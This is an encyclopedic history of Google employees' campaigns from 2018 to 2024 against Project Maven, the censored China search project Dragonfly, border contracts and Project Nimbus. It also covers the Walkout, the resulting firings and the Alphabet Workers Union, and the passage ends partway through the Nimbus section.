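# Google employee activism against military and surveillance AI, 2018 to 2024

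## Project Maven, the employees' letter and Google's 2018 promises

Between 2018 and 2024, Google employees tried to stop the company from selling or building AI and cloud systems for armies, border police and a government that practices censorship. They used letters, resignations, a walkout, petitions, a union and finally sit-ins. The first campaign opposed Google's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that uses machine learning to find objects in drone and other surveillance imagery. Thousands of employees signed a letter against that work in the spring of 2018. By mid-June, Google had said it would let the contract lapse and had published its AI Principles, which ruled out work on weapons. People usually describe Maven as a win for the employees, and it mostly was, though they got less than they asked for.

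### Dissent at Google before 2018

Google had encouraged its staff to argue with management for most of its history. Employees could question senior executives at a weekly all-hands meeting called TGIF, and between meetings they debated on tens of thousands of internal mailing lists and message boards, according to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), for which Kowitt interviewed 32 current and former employees. The company's motto, "Don't be evil", was part of this culture. Paul Buchheit, the engineer usually credited with it, told Kowitt that it was never a black-and-white standard, but that "any arbitrary employee was empowered to ask" whether a project met it.

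Internal protest at Google sometimes worked. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US government surveillance, several engineers confronted Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, over claims that the company had helped the government, and threatened to resign. A former executive recalled in BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) that Hölzle told the engineers he supported them. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones led a successful push against a rule that made people use their real names on Google's social network. These disputes stayed inside the company, and Fong-Jones told Kowitt that colleagues would once have shunned anyone who spoke to the press without approval.

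The law gave employees much less protection than the culture did. Most US employers can dismiss a worker at any time and for almost any reason, but they may not punish "protected concerted activity", meaning joint action by employees over pay or working conditions. A federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), enforces this rule. It is much less clear whether the rule covers a protest about a company's customers. Google argued in 2021 that one such protest was "purely political" and did not seek better terms of employment, according to Slashdot's *Google Says Staff Have No Right To Protest Its Choice of Clients*. The law professor Catherine Fisk told the public broadcaster KQED that Google might be able to draw a different line, under which employees may say that drones are bad but lose protection if they accuse the company itself of immorality. She added that software engineers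 arguably have more power in the labor market than most US employees. In 2018 that power probably mattered more than any legal protection, since a letter telling Google to get out of "the business of war" was close to the line Fisk described.

### What Maven did, and what Google supplied

The Defense Department set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary at the time, later said that 21 analysts working full-time on footage from a single sensor system, Gorgon Stare, got through about 15 percent of it, according to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018).

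Project Maven's software was meant to do the first review of drone video. A program trained on labeled images searches the video for objects in 38 classes the Pentagon wanted to detect, including vehicles, and labels each one it finds. Kate Conger, one of the two reporters who broke the story for the technology site Gizmodo, described the labeling to WNYC Studios as "this house is a house, this car is a car". The program can also follow an object as it moves, and Maven gave the Pentagon a way to track individuals as they came and went from different places. A human analyst reviews the images the program flags and decides what they show. Anything the military then does with the analyst's conclusion, including a strike, happens outside the software.

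In Google's first public account of its role, a spokesperson told Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, that the company was running a pilot that gave the department programming interfaces for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, for use on unclassified data. Because TensorFlow is free and open source, this account implied that Google was providing very little. An internal timeline that reporters obtained for The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes more extensive work. The general leading Maven visited in October 2017 and met 50 members of the Google team working on it. A week later, Google staff went to Beale Air Force Base to meet the Air Force analysts who would test the product from June 2018. The engineers worked with the military on the user interface as well as on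 detection, classification and "(limited) tracking", and were considering "more challenging use-cases". The spokesperson's statement may have been accurate, but it left out the custom engineering that the employees objected to.

Google was no more open about the money. It had signed in September 2017 as a subcontractor, through a Virginia firm called ECS Federal, on terms that barred either side from announcing the deal without the other's consent. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In emails that The Intercept published at the end of May 2018, Aileen Black of Google's defense sales team put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million. Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, which was more than Greene had told staff. Black also wrote that spending was budgeted at $250 million a year as the program grew. The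 Intercept took that figure as Google's expected revenue, but it could refer to the whole program's budget, of which Google might have won only a share. On June 8 Greene told staff in an email that she "did not always have accurate information", and that she had held back a correction because it would leak and start another round of press coverage.

Black valued the deal for more than its price. She linked it to the Pentagon's coming move to cloud computing and called the department's fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless". Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned that military AI was "red meat to the media". Black predicted that news of the deal would get out and suggested that Google announce it on its own terms, but the company never did.

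### The letter, the resignations and the refusal

A few senior engineers knew about Maven before most of the company and raised objections internally. Early in 2018 a group in the cloud division refused to build an air gap, a security feature that cuts a network off from the internet, as classified work requires. An air gap also prevents a supplier from seeing how a customer uses its software on that network. BNN Bloomberg's sources said that Hölzle postponed the feature after hearing the engineers out, though one person remembered only a reduction in its scope. Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine", and current and former employees credited them with setting off the larger protest. The feature was not very difficult technically, and Google could have found other people to build it.

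Most staff outside the cloud unit learned of Maven in February 2018, five months after Google signed the contract, when an employee wrote an unsanctioned post about it on an internal platform. Gizmodo reported on the project in March. A group of employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and their letter reached the *New York Times* in April.

In their letter, the employees demanded that Google cancel Maven at once and "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The full text, in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, takes up less than a page, and much of it concerns Google's interests. The signatories predicted that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand" and its ability to hire, when the company was already struggling to keep the public's trust.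 They answered the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part by saying that Google's history, its motto and its reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart. Their moral argument comes near the end, where they wrote that a company cannot "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies to third parties, and that helping the US government with military surveillance, and "potentially lethal outcomes", was unacceptable.

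About 3,100 people had signed when the letter became public, and around 4,000 had by the middle of May. Later counts were higher, at more than 4,600 in a June report carried by Firstpost and nearly 5,000 in Kowitt's history. BNN Bloomberg estimated that 4,000 was roughly 5 percent of Google's full-time staff. The signers included dozens of senior engineers, according to the *New York Times* report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*.

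Organizers made sure somebody asked about Maven at TGIF every week. They handed out stickers, made memes and kept count of people who quit over the contract, and a few employees stopped interviewing job candidates. Management held three town halls on the ethics of AI. At one TGIF, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid working on military technology asked how she could let executives know that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, replied that being able to ask the question there already gave her a powerful voice.

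Gizmodo reported in May that about a dozen employees had resigned. Many wrote accounts of their reasons, which colleagues collected in an internal document. Some objected to the use of AI in drone warfare itself, while others objected to the company's wider political decisions and the loss of users' trust that might follow. One told Gizmodo, "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google" (reprinted in Common Dreams, 2018). Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland who said her work would have enabled later stages of Maven, told Kowitt that the contract put Google "several steps toward killer drones flying around". Tyler Breisacher, a developer who left in April after about seven years, complained more about management's silence over the contract and the uses of the software.

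Academics joined the protest in May by signing the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. The letter opened with more than 90 signatures and had more than 700 by June. The academics backed the employees' demands and also called on Google not to put the personal data it collects to military use and to support a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

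### Was Maven "non-offensive"?

Google responded that Maven was for "non-offensive uses only", because the software merely flagged images for people to review. Greene added that it would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons.

The signatories did not dispute Greene's assurances. They wrote that the assurances ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that the military, once it had the technology, could easily use it to assist with the rest. The evidence favors them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reviewed the public record in April 2018 and concluded that Maven would flag people and objects for human review and that missile strikes on them would sometimes follow. Conger and Cameron noted reports that the military had been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017. Work, who was defending the program, agreed that the analysis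 "might end up with us taking a shot". The term "non-offensive" fairly described what the software showed analysts, but not the purpose of their work.

The employees objected to contributing to strikes, and human review does not remove that contribution. It does allow a person to catch false detections, and it means the system does not choose targets by itself.

A harder problem for the letter is where its reasoning stops. Email and weather forecasts also help an army fight, and the signatories never defined "warfare technology". Their best reply is that Google was more closely involved here than when it supplies an ordinary email account, because it was adapting this product to find things in drone footage and working with the Air Force analysts who would use it.

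### Why Google let the contract lapse

On June 1, 2018, Greene told cloud staff at their weekly meeting that Google would work on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019. "There will be no follow-on to Maven", she said, according to *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), a Bloomberg report published by Fortune. This was a partial concession, because the letter's first demand had been immediate cancellation. The Intercept (2018) reported the same day that Google had not promised to stay out of other military AI. Maven continued under other contractors and later grew.

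The most direct evidence that the protest caused the decision is Greene's own explanation. Three people at the meeting told Gizmodo, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*, that Greene said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. She also said that Google had taken on the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively. The sales emails also support this conclusion, because they show that in September 2017 Google's negotiators regarded Maven as a growing program and a way into a far bigger contract. Nothing on the public record suggests that the business case had got worse by the following June, apart from the protest and the publicity around it.

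Pichai gave a different account. "We don't run the company by referendum", he said at a *New York Times* conference later that year, adding that he had listened to people who actually worked on AI. Greene, too, reminded staff that Maven had always been an 18-month contract. Neither remark offers much of an alternative explanation. The contract's length set when Google had to decide about renewal but did not determine what it would decide. The AI specialists Pichai consulted were presumably mostly Google employees too, and he did not say that they had reached their view independently of the protest. A chief executive also has an obvious reason to deny that petitions work. It is unclear from the record whether the signatures, the resignations and the threat to hiring, or the headlines had the most influence. These pressures came at the same time, and employees contributed to all of them.

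### The objection from the Pentagon's side

Work made the fullest case against the employees at a conference on June 26, 2018. He said Maven was meant to be the "least objectionable" task the department could offer a technology company. The employees worried that the software might help take lives, but Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) quotes him asking, "But what if it saves American lives?" He gave 500 American or 500 allied lives as examples, and argued that better analysis could prevent a terrorist attack or an errant strike. He said the employees had created "an enormous moral hazard", apparently meaning that they kept themselves free of blame while others bore the risk. C4ISRNET (2018) reported that he called their reasoning "a bank shot", since people would review the data before any strike. He also asked why the same employees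 had not objected to Google's new AI research center in Beijing, when China's policy of "civil-military fusion" meant that the army would use whatever the center produced.

The employees had already answered part of this. Their letter was about what Google should build, and they could hold that view while accepting that the Pentagon needs help with its video. Some also told Kowitt that talk of supporting "our" military did not always persuade a workforce spread around the world. Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher who spoke later at the same event, said that counting lives saved obscures a technology's second- and third-order effects. Work's figure of 500 was hypothetical, and neither he nor the employees had an estimate of how Maven would affect casualties.

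Work's point about Beijing is more uncomfortable, because the letter does not mention China. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. The route from a research center in Beijing to a Chinese weapon is at least as indirect as the route from Maven to a drone strike, yet he accepted the first and dismissed the second.

### The AI Principles

Greene had told staff in April that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them, Fortune (2018) reported. Pichai published them on June 7. The post from Google sets out seven general objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and then four kinds of AI that the company "will not design or deploy". Each of the four has qualifying words that matter:

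- Technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Where there is a material risk of harm, Google may still go ahead if it believes that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". This is a balancing test, and Google does the balancing.
- Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury. A system with some other main purpose falls outside the ban, as does one that contributes to injury indirectly.
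- Technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Other surveillance remains open, and the post does not name the norms.
- Technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The test is the purpose of the product, which leaves room for a lawful product that a customer puts to unlawful use.

It is unclear whether these rules would have stopped Maven. Google could have repeated its "non-offensive" defense, saying that the software's principal purpose was to sort video and that a human analyst stood between it and any injury. An opponent could have replied that finding people for possible strikes directly facilitates injury. The post partly supports this reply, because one of the factors Google promised to weigh was whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or "developing custom solutions", and Maven was custom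 work. But Google promised only to weigh that factor, so it could still have gone ahead.

The employees had asked for a ban on all warfare technology, but Pichai wrote that Google would continue to work with governments and the military in many areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The employees had also asked for enforcement. In his post, Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern business decisions, but he named nobody outside the company to check them, although EFF had suggested an independent board with the power to veto parts of a project. He also wrote that Google was willing to adapt its approach over time, and in February 2025 the company removed the list of excluded uses.

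### JEDI

The first large test of Google's promises came within months, over the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years to move Defense Department data and computing to the cloud. Black had linked the contract to Maven in 2017, and Greene's division was still pursuing it on the day she announced the end of Maven. On October 8, 2018, Google said it would not bid.

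Google gave two reasons for withdrawing from the bidding in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. It "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles, and parts of the contract were "out of scope with our current government certifications". Detrick (2018) reported in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* that Google also disliked the Pentagon's plan to award the whole contract to a single supplier.

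The second reason was a serious obstacle by itself, because Google was approved to handle government data only at the "moderate" security level, while Amazon and Microsoft held higher clearances. BNN Bloomberg had reported in June that without measures such as the air gap, Google might struggle to win portions of JEDI. The employees may therefore have affected the outcome both through the principles that followed their letter and through nine engineers' refusal to build the air gap. It is hard to say how much either mattered, because Google was behind its rivals on certification before the engineers refused, and a company that expects to lose a bid has reason to prefer an ethical explanation. Detrick also found the timing odd, since the principles were four months old and Google withdrew only four days before bids were due.

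According to Edwards (2018), Black said that Google would keep seeking cloud work from the Pentagon and other agencies despite the decision. Black also said that the company was "heavily pursuing" contracts that let the government use several cloud suppliers at once.

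## Dragonfly, the Walkout and the protests of 2019

In June 2018 Robert Work asked why the employees who objected to Maven had not objected to Google's research center in Beijing. Five weeks later most of them learned about Dragonfly, Google's project to build a search engine for China that would comply with state censorship. Some of the people who had organized against Maven then organized against Dragonfly. Google eventually dropped the project, although the employees' letters were probably not the main reason.

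### What Dragonfly would have done

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010, when it withdrew, citing limits on free speech and the hacking of activists' Gmail accounts. In 2016, Pichai and a handful of other executives began to discuss going back, and engineers started on a prototype phone app early the next year, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018).

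The engineers first had to work out which results the Chinese state would block. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory that passed its visitors' searches on to Baidu, the country's main search engine. Engineers sampled those searches, looked at the sites Google would return for each, and used a tool called BeaconTower to check which ones China's national firewall blocked. They built the resulting list of thousands of banned sites into the prototype, according to The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018). The list included Wikipedia and the BBC. Leaked documents quoted in Slashdot's *Google Plans To Launch Censored Search Engine In China, Leaked Documents Reveal* (2018) describe a notice warning users that some results might be missing. The app would show nothing for certain blacklisted queries. The blacklist included "human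 rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize".

The prototype also tied each person's searches to their phone number. According to The Intercept's *Google China Prototype Links Searches to Phone Numbers* (2018), Google would have run the service with a Chinese partner whose staff could update the blacklist. The data centers would probably have been in Beijing or Shanghai. Chinese security agencies could then have found out who had searched for what.

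Pichai defended the project in October 2018 as an experiment. He said the engine could answer 99 percent of queries and give people better information than existing Chinese services, for example about medical treatments. Some employees agreed, and one sent the news site TechCrunch an unsigned letter arguing that Dragonfly fitted Google's mission of making information accessible. If Pichai's figure was right, the benefit could have been large. But it would not have resolved the concern about linking searches to phone numbers, because the people most at risk were those who would make the other 1 percent of queries.

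Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, led the privacy review of Dragonfly in 2017. He and his colleagues concluded that China would expect Google to act as part of the Communist Party's system of policing and surveillance, and that the company would find it difficult or impossible to resist government requests. Zunger told The Intercept that senior executives held the meeting about the review without notifying him, and that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, wanted the review to be a formality. Three other people who worked on Dragonfly supported his account of Beaumont. A Google security and privacy director denied that anyone had sidelined the reviewers.

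### The employees' letters

Google had told only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees about Dragonfly when The Intercept published the first report on the project, *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal*, on August 1, 2018. Managers had warned some of those employees that they could lose their jobs for discussing it with colleagues. Most of the staff therefore learned about Dragonfly from the news. Executives responded to the report by cutting off access to internal documents about the project.

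About 1,400 employees had signed a letter of protest by the middle of August, and the total later passed 1,700, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google employees are quitting over the company's secretive China search project*. The full text is in Gizmodo's *Here's the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership in Protest*. It does not include a demand to cancel Dragonfly. The signatories said they were discussing the ethics of the project elsewhere, and asked here for four things that would let them know about such projects and judge them:

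- an ethics review that included rank-and-file employees;
- ombudspeople, with employees having a meaningful say in who they were;
- enough transparency for each employee to make an ethical choice about what to work on;
- published ethical assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and the air-gapped version of Google's cloud, the product that the "Group of Nine" had resisted.

Google kept building Dragonfly after adopting the AI Principles, so the signatories concluded that "the Principles alone are not enough". Opponents thought the project broke the rule against technologies whose purpose contravenes human rights. Google could have answered that the purpose of a search engine is to find things and that censorship was merely a legal condition of offering one in China. Employees had no way to contest that reading because only executives decided whether a project complied.

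Organizers kept the campaign inside the company for three months because they thought private negotiation would work better. Executives still would not answer their questions, and on November 27 a group of 11 published an open letter under their own names. By the next afternoon 445 employees had signed, including two directors and 36 managers, according to The Intercept's *Hundreds of Google Employees Tell Bosses to Cancel Censored Search* (2018). This time they demanded that Google cancel Dragonfly. Google employees (2018) wrote that their opposition was "not about China" and that they objected to technologies that help the powerful oppress the vulnerable anywhere. They also argued that giving way to Beijing would make it harder to refuse other governments. Fewer people signed than in August, but that does not mean opposition had shrunk, since many had signed the August letter anonymously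 and this one made their names public.

Google employee Liz Fong-Jones proposed a strike if the company launched Dragonfly without a proper privacy review, and colleagues gave more than $200,000 to a fund for people who might leave their jobs.

### Jack Poulson and Tech Inquiry

Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, believed he was one of about five employees who resigned over Dragonfly that summer. He had not known about the project, but he worked on search accuracy across languages, and Google could have used his work in it without telling him.

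Poulson told The Intercept (2018) that the plan violated the AI Principles and that storing data in mainland China would expose activists and journalists to the security agencies. In his resignation letter, he warned that other countries would use the example to demand Google's compliance too. He had spent three weeks asking executives where they would stop agreeing to Chinese demands and was told "I don't know either", according to Oman Observer's *Google's China plan spurs inquiry from US lawmakers, staff departures*. Colleagues urged him to wait because Google might still decide against a launch. He replied that he had some chance of affecting the decision only if he resigned before it was made. His last day was August 31.

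In September, Poulson wrote to a Senate committee that he could verify the prototype let Google's Chinese partner look up a person's searches by phone number. He also described a "catastrophic failure" of the privacy review. The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* (2018) reports that, according to sources, reviewers had approved parts of the code after being told that it involved no user data, and later felt that their colleagues had deliberately misled them.

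Poulson founded Tech Inquiry in 2019. The nonprofit uses public records to trace what technology companies sell to governments, and Tech Brew (2021) credited it with new details about Maven. Its first large study, *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Poulson, 2020), covered four and a half years of US federal contracts. Poulson ranked companies within each agency instead of adding up dollars, because the records give several values for the same contract. For JEDI, which Microsoft won in 2019, they list zero as the amount the Pentagon was bound to pay and $10 billion as the maximum.

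Among well-known technology companies, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be staying out of major military and police contracts. Many of the other companies' deals were subcontracts, as Google's Maven work had been, and subcontracts are harder to find. Microsoft had more than 5,000 of them, and Amazon and Google had several hundred each, according to Marketplace's *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (2020). Poulson concluded that Google was avoiding direct work on weapons while still supplying the Pentagon with cloud computing and cybersecurity, and that it had left the JEDI competition mainly to limit the embarrassment of losing. The protests had limited what Google sold to the military but had not ended those sales. A later Tech Inquiry estimate, cited by Brown University's Costs of War project, put awards from 2018 to 2022 at $4.3 billion for Google's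 parent company, $13.5 billion for Microsoft and $10.2 billion for Amazon. The ranking is probably more reliable than the totals, given Poulson's warning about contract values.

### Why Google dropped Dragonfly

Dragonfly was already in some trouble before anyone outside the project heard of it. Managers had told the team that the main barrier to a launch was the US trade war with China, which had slowed talks with the officials whose approval Google needed. In a December 2018 message to staff, published by The Intercept (2019), the executive Caesar Sengupta recalled telling them in July that "we did not feel we could make much progress right now". Google might therefore have missed its planned launch date, between January and April 2019, even without protests. But it had not given up, and in July the head of search, Ben Gomes, told engineers to have the product ready to be "brought off the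 shelf and quickly deployed".

A dispute over data stopped the engineering. Google's privacy staff are supposed to review any analysis of people's searches, but they learned about the use of 265.com from a news report in August. They confronted the executives in charge, and Google barred the engineers from using the data. The team had to switch to Chinese-language searches by people in countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which were too different to help refine results for China. Google then moved several groups of engineers to other projects. Two sources told The Intercept that this had effectively ended the work.

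The employees' clearest contribution came from a few specialists doing their ordinary jobs rather than from the petitions. They could act only because a reporter, relying on leaks from people inside Google, had exposed the data collection. Sources also credited the wider backlash inside and outside the company with forcing executives to shelve the plan. It is hard to say how much the letters contributed.

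Congress mostly obtained public statements from Google. Senators wrote to the company in August, 16 lawmakers wrote in September, and Vice President Mike Pence called for an end to Dragonfly. In December Pichai told a congressional hearing that Google had no plans to launch it "right now".

Many employees did not trust that wording, and a group of them began to monitor Google's code. They counted about 500 changes to the Dragonfly apps in December and more than 400 over January and February, and found about 100 people still assigned to the project's budget. This was weak evidence of a revival, because by January and February activity had fallen toward the bottom of the normal range of 150 to 500 changes a month, and the remaining changes could have come from people finishing old work. The Intercept knew of six employees who had quit since December, partly over Dragonfly and how executives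 had handled it.

On July 16, 2019, Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told the Senate of Dragonfly, "Yes, we have terminated that", according to a transcript from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019). Google told BuzzFeed News (2019) that this was nothing new, since it had said in March that no work was under way. Employees had wanted Google to promise to stay out of censored search in future, but it did not.

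### The Walkout

The Walkout of November 1, 2018 was about sexual harassment, not AI. A week earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that Google asked Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, to resign over an allegation of sexual misconduct, which he denied, and gave him a $90 million exit package. More than 20,000 employees and contractors around the world walked out.

It belongs in this history because the same people and methods were involved. Meredith Whittaker, one of the seven main organizers, had written the Maven letter. The organizers put the protest together in under three days, using the internal networks and the public list of demands that the AI campaigns had relied on. They made five demands:

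- **An end to forced arbitration**, which kept employees' complaints out of court. Google dropped it for harassment claims within days and for all employee disputes in early 2019.
- **An end to inequality in pay and opportunity.** Google largely restated existing commitments.
- **A public report on sexual harassment.** Google produced one for staff only.
- **A clear and safe process for reporting misconduct.** Google made some improvements.
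- **A chief diversity officer who answered directly to the chief executive, and an employee representative on the board.** Google agreed to neither.

The last demand resembles the Dragonfly letter's call for employee representatives, and Google responded to both in the same way. It was willing to change particular policies under pressure, but not to give employees a formal share in its decisions.

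### The advisory council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an outside body to advise it on AI. Five of its eight members were academics: the economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the computer scientists De Kai and Joanna Bryson, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The others were William Burns, a former US diplomat; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year and had no power to stop a project, which made it much weaker than the independent board with a veto that EFF had suggested during the Maven dispute.

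More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James over her opposition to legal protections for transgender people and her views on immigration. Google had wanted a range of political opinion, and James later wrote that employees had met her with hostility instead of discussion. An advisory body does lose something if it excludes views held by a large part of the public. The petitioners argued that AI tends to do most harm to groups that already face discrimination, and that Google had given those groups little voice while giving a seat to someone who opposed their rights. The appointment of Gibbens, a drone executive, drew a separate objection because it reopened the argument over military work.

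Acquisti withdrew within days. On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment". The employees' quick victory left Google without even a weak outside check on its AI work.

### The retaliation claims, and Whittaker after Google

Whittaker had campaigned against the council. Later that April, she and Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube and another Walkout organizer, told colleagues that Google was punishing them. Whittaker said that shortly after the council ended, managers told her she would have to give up her work on AI ethics and at the AI Now Institute, a New York University research center she had co-founded in 2017. Stapleton said that her manager had demoted her and suggested medical leave although she was not ill, and that Google reversed the demotion, at least on paper, after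 she hired a lawyer.

Google denied retaliation and said it often reorganized teams and reassigned people. The timing fits the women's account, but Google was reorganizing parts of its AI work in the same period, and outsiders cannot know why it made either decision. Employees held a sit-in over the claims on May 1. By July, four of the seven main organizers had left, including both women.

Whittaker continued at AI Now, became a senior adviser on AI to the head of the Federal Trade Commission in November 2021, and has been president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app, since September 2022. She mainly argues that modern AI grew out of the business of surveillance. In her account, the basic techniques are decades old and became powerful once a few companies had built up the data and computing capacity to sell targeted advertising. AI gives those companies new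 reasons to collect data and new ways to use it. She called AI "a surveillance technology" at a technology conference in 2023. In an interview at the South by Southwest festival in March 2025, she extended the argument to AI agents, saying that an agent that books concert tickets and tells a user's friends needs access to the browser, payment card, calendar and messages, and will probably send much of that data to a company's servers.

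Her account fits Google better than OpenAI, which trained its early models largely on public text and had no advertising business at the time. But OpenAI still needed a giant company's computers, which supports her point about concentrated power.

In a 2020 NBC News report on Tech Inquiry's findings, excerpted by Kalbag, Whittaker also drew on her experience of how companies talk to their staff. She said that firms assure workers a surveillance program is for "disaster relief and not drone targeting", and compared this to marketing aimed at the public.

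### The border petition and the firings

In August 2019 more than 1,000 employees signed a petition asking Google not to bid for a cloud contract with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). They also asked Google to promise publicly not to work for CBP, or for the agencies that detain immigrants and hold migrant children, until those agencies stopped abusing human rights. Google made no such promise, and in 2020 CBP agreed to use Google's cloud technology in its AI projects.

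By then Google had become less tolerant of internal protest. On November 25, 2019 it fired Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman, some of whom had worked on the border petition. Google told staff that the four had repeatedly broken its data-security rules by searching for and sharing material unrelated to their jobs, and that some of the searches had involved colleagues' calendars. The four replied that the documents were open to employees and that Google was punishing them for organizing. Google had hired IRI Consultants, a firm known for helping employers oppose unions. In December Google also fired Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer who had written a browser notice that reminded colleagues of their right to organize when they visited the firm's website. Google said that she had misused her access to its systems.

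In December 2020, a month before employees announced the Alphabet Workers Union, the NLRB's prosecutors issued a complaint, which is an accusation rather than a ruling. In it, they accused Google of unlawful surveillance and of illegally firing Berland and Spiers, but left out the other three fired employees. The agency added them in 2021, after its leadership changed. This directly raised the question of whether the law protects protests about a customer, and Google responded that the border campaign was "purely political".

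The case also revealed "Project Vivian", Google's campaign against unionization between late 2018 and early 2020. Google withheld many of the documents as confidential legal advice. In January 2022 a judge ordered it to hand over most of those he had reviewed, and quoted a Google employment lawyer who described the aim as convincing employees that "unions suck". Google said that it had decided not to use the ideas and that the firings were about data security. The documents make it more likely that management was thinking about organizing, but they do not prove that Google fired the five for it.

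Google settled privately with Berland in 2021 and with the others in 2022. The settlements ended the case before the judge decided whether US law protects employees who protest their company's choice of customers.

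## Project Nimbus, the 2024 sit-ins and the court cases

Google settled the last of the 2019 firing cases in 2022. By then, some of its employees had formed a union, and others were campaigning against Project Nimbus, the contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. In April 2024, Google fired about fifty people over sit-ins against the contract. Their cases have reopened the question of whether the law protects workers' protests about their employer's customers.

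### The Alphabet Workers Union

Employees announced the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021, with a little over 200 members and the backing of the Communications Workers of America. Its leaders, the software engineers Parul Koul and Chewy Shaw, wrote in the *New York Times* that earlier protests had won concessions one at a time and that workers needed a lasting organization. Their complaints included Google's AI work for the Defense Department and its handling of harassment.

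Most US unions try to win a vote among a defined group of workers, because an employer must bargain with a union that wins. The Alphabet Workers Union chose to be a minority union, which anyone can join without a vote. This let it admit the temporary staff and contractors who made up about half of Google's workforce and who legally worked for other firms. It cannot make Alphabet negotiate, but it can collect dues, file charges with the NLRB, help members in disputes and generate publicity. By 2023 it had about 1,400 members, equal to less than 1 percent of Alphabet's direct employees.

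Majority support would not have given the union control over military contracts either. Employers have to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but the law generally lets management choose products and customers.

In its first months, the union took up the case of Shannon Wait, a data-center contractor in South Carolina whose employer had suspended her, and the resulting settlement affirmed workers' right to discuss their pay. In 2023, a group of YouTube Music contractors in Texas voted 41 to 0 to join. The NLRB held that Google was their joint employer and had to bargain, but Google refused. On military and surveillance work, the union could only try to persuade Google. Its founders wanted workers to be free to decline projects that conflicted with their values, but Google never agreed. The campaign against Nimbus came mainly from a separate and looser group, No Tech for Apartheid.

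### What Nimbus supplies

Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021, Google and Amazon agreed to build data centers in Israel and store public bodies' data in the cloud. The contract bars them from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. Israeli officials had anticipated a campaign against the deal. When reporters asked in 2021 whether the companies could pull out under pressure from a boycott, a Finance Ministry lawyer replied that the terms of the tender ruled it out. Employees who opposed Nimbus were asking Google to break a contract, whereas those who opposed Maven had only needed it not to renew an 18-month one.

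In July 2022 The Intercept published training material that Google had prepared for Nimbus users. It covered tools that detect faces, sort images into categories, track objects through video and estimate the emotion in pictures, speech and text. The material described face detection, which finds a face in an image, but not face recognition, which identifies whose face it is. But it also covered AutoML, a Google service that lets customers train models on their own data and so build tools that Google did not sell ready-made. The material showed what was available to Israeli agencies, but not which of them used it or for what.

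In October 2025, the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed more of the contract in reports on leaked Finance Ministry documents. The documents included a finalized version of the contract, according to *No Restrictions and a Secret Wink*, The Wire's republication of the +972 article. Israel had made two demands because it expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the West Bank and Gaza.

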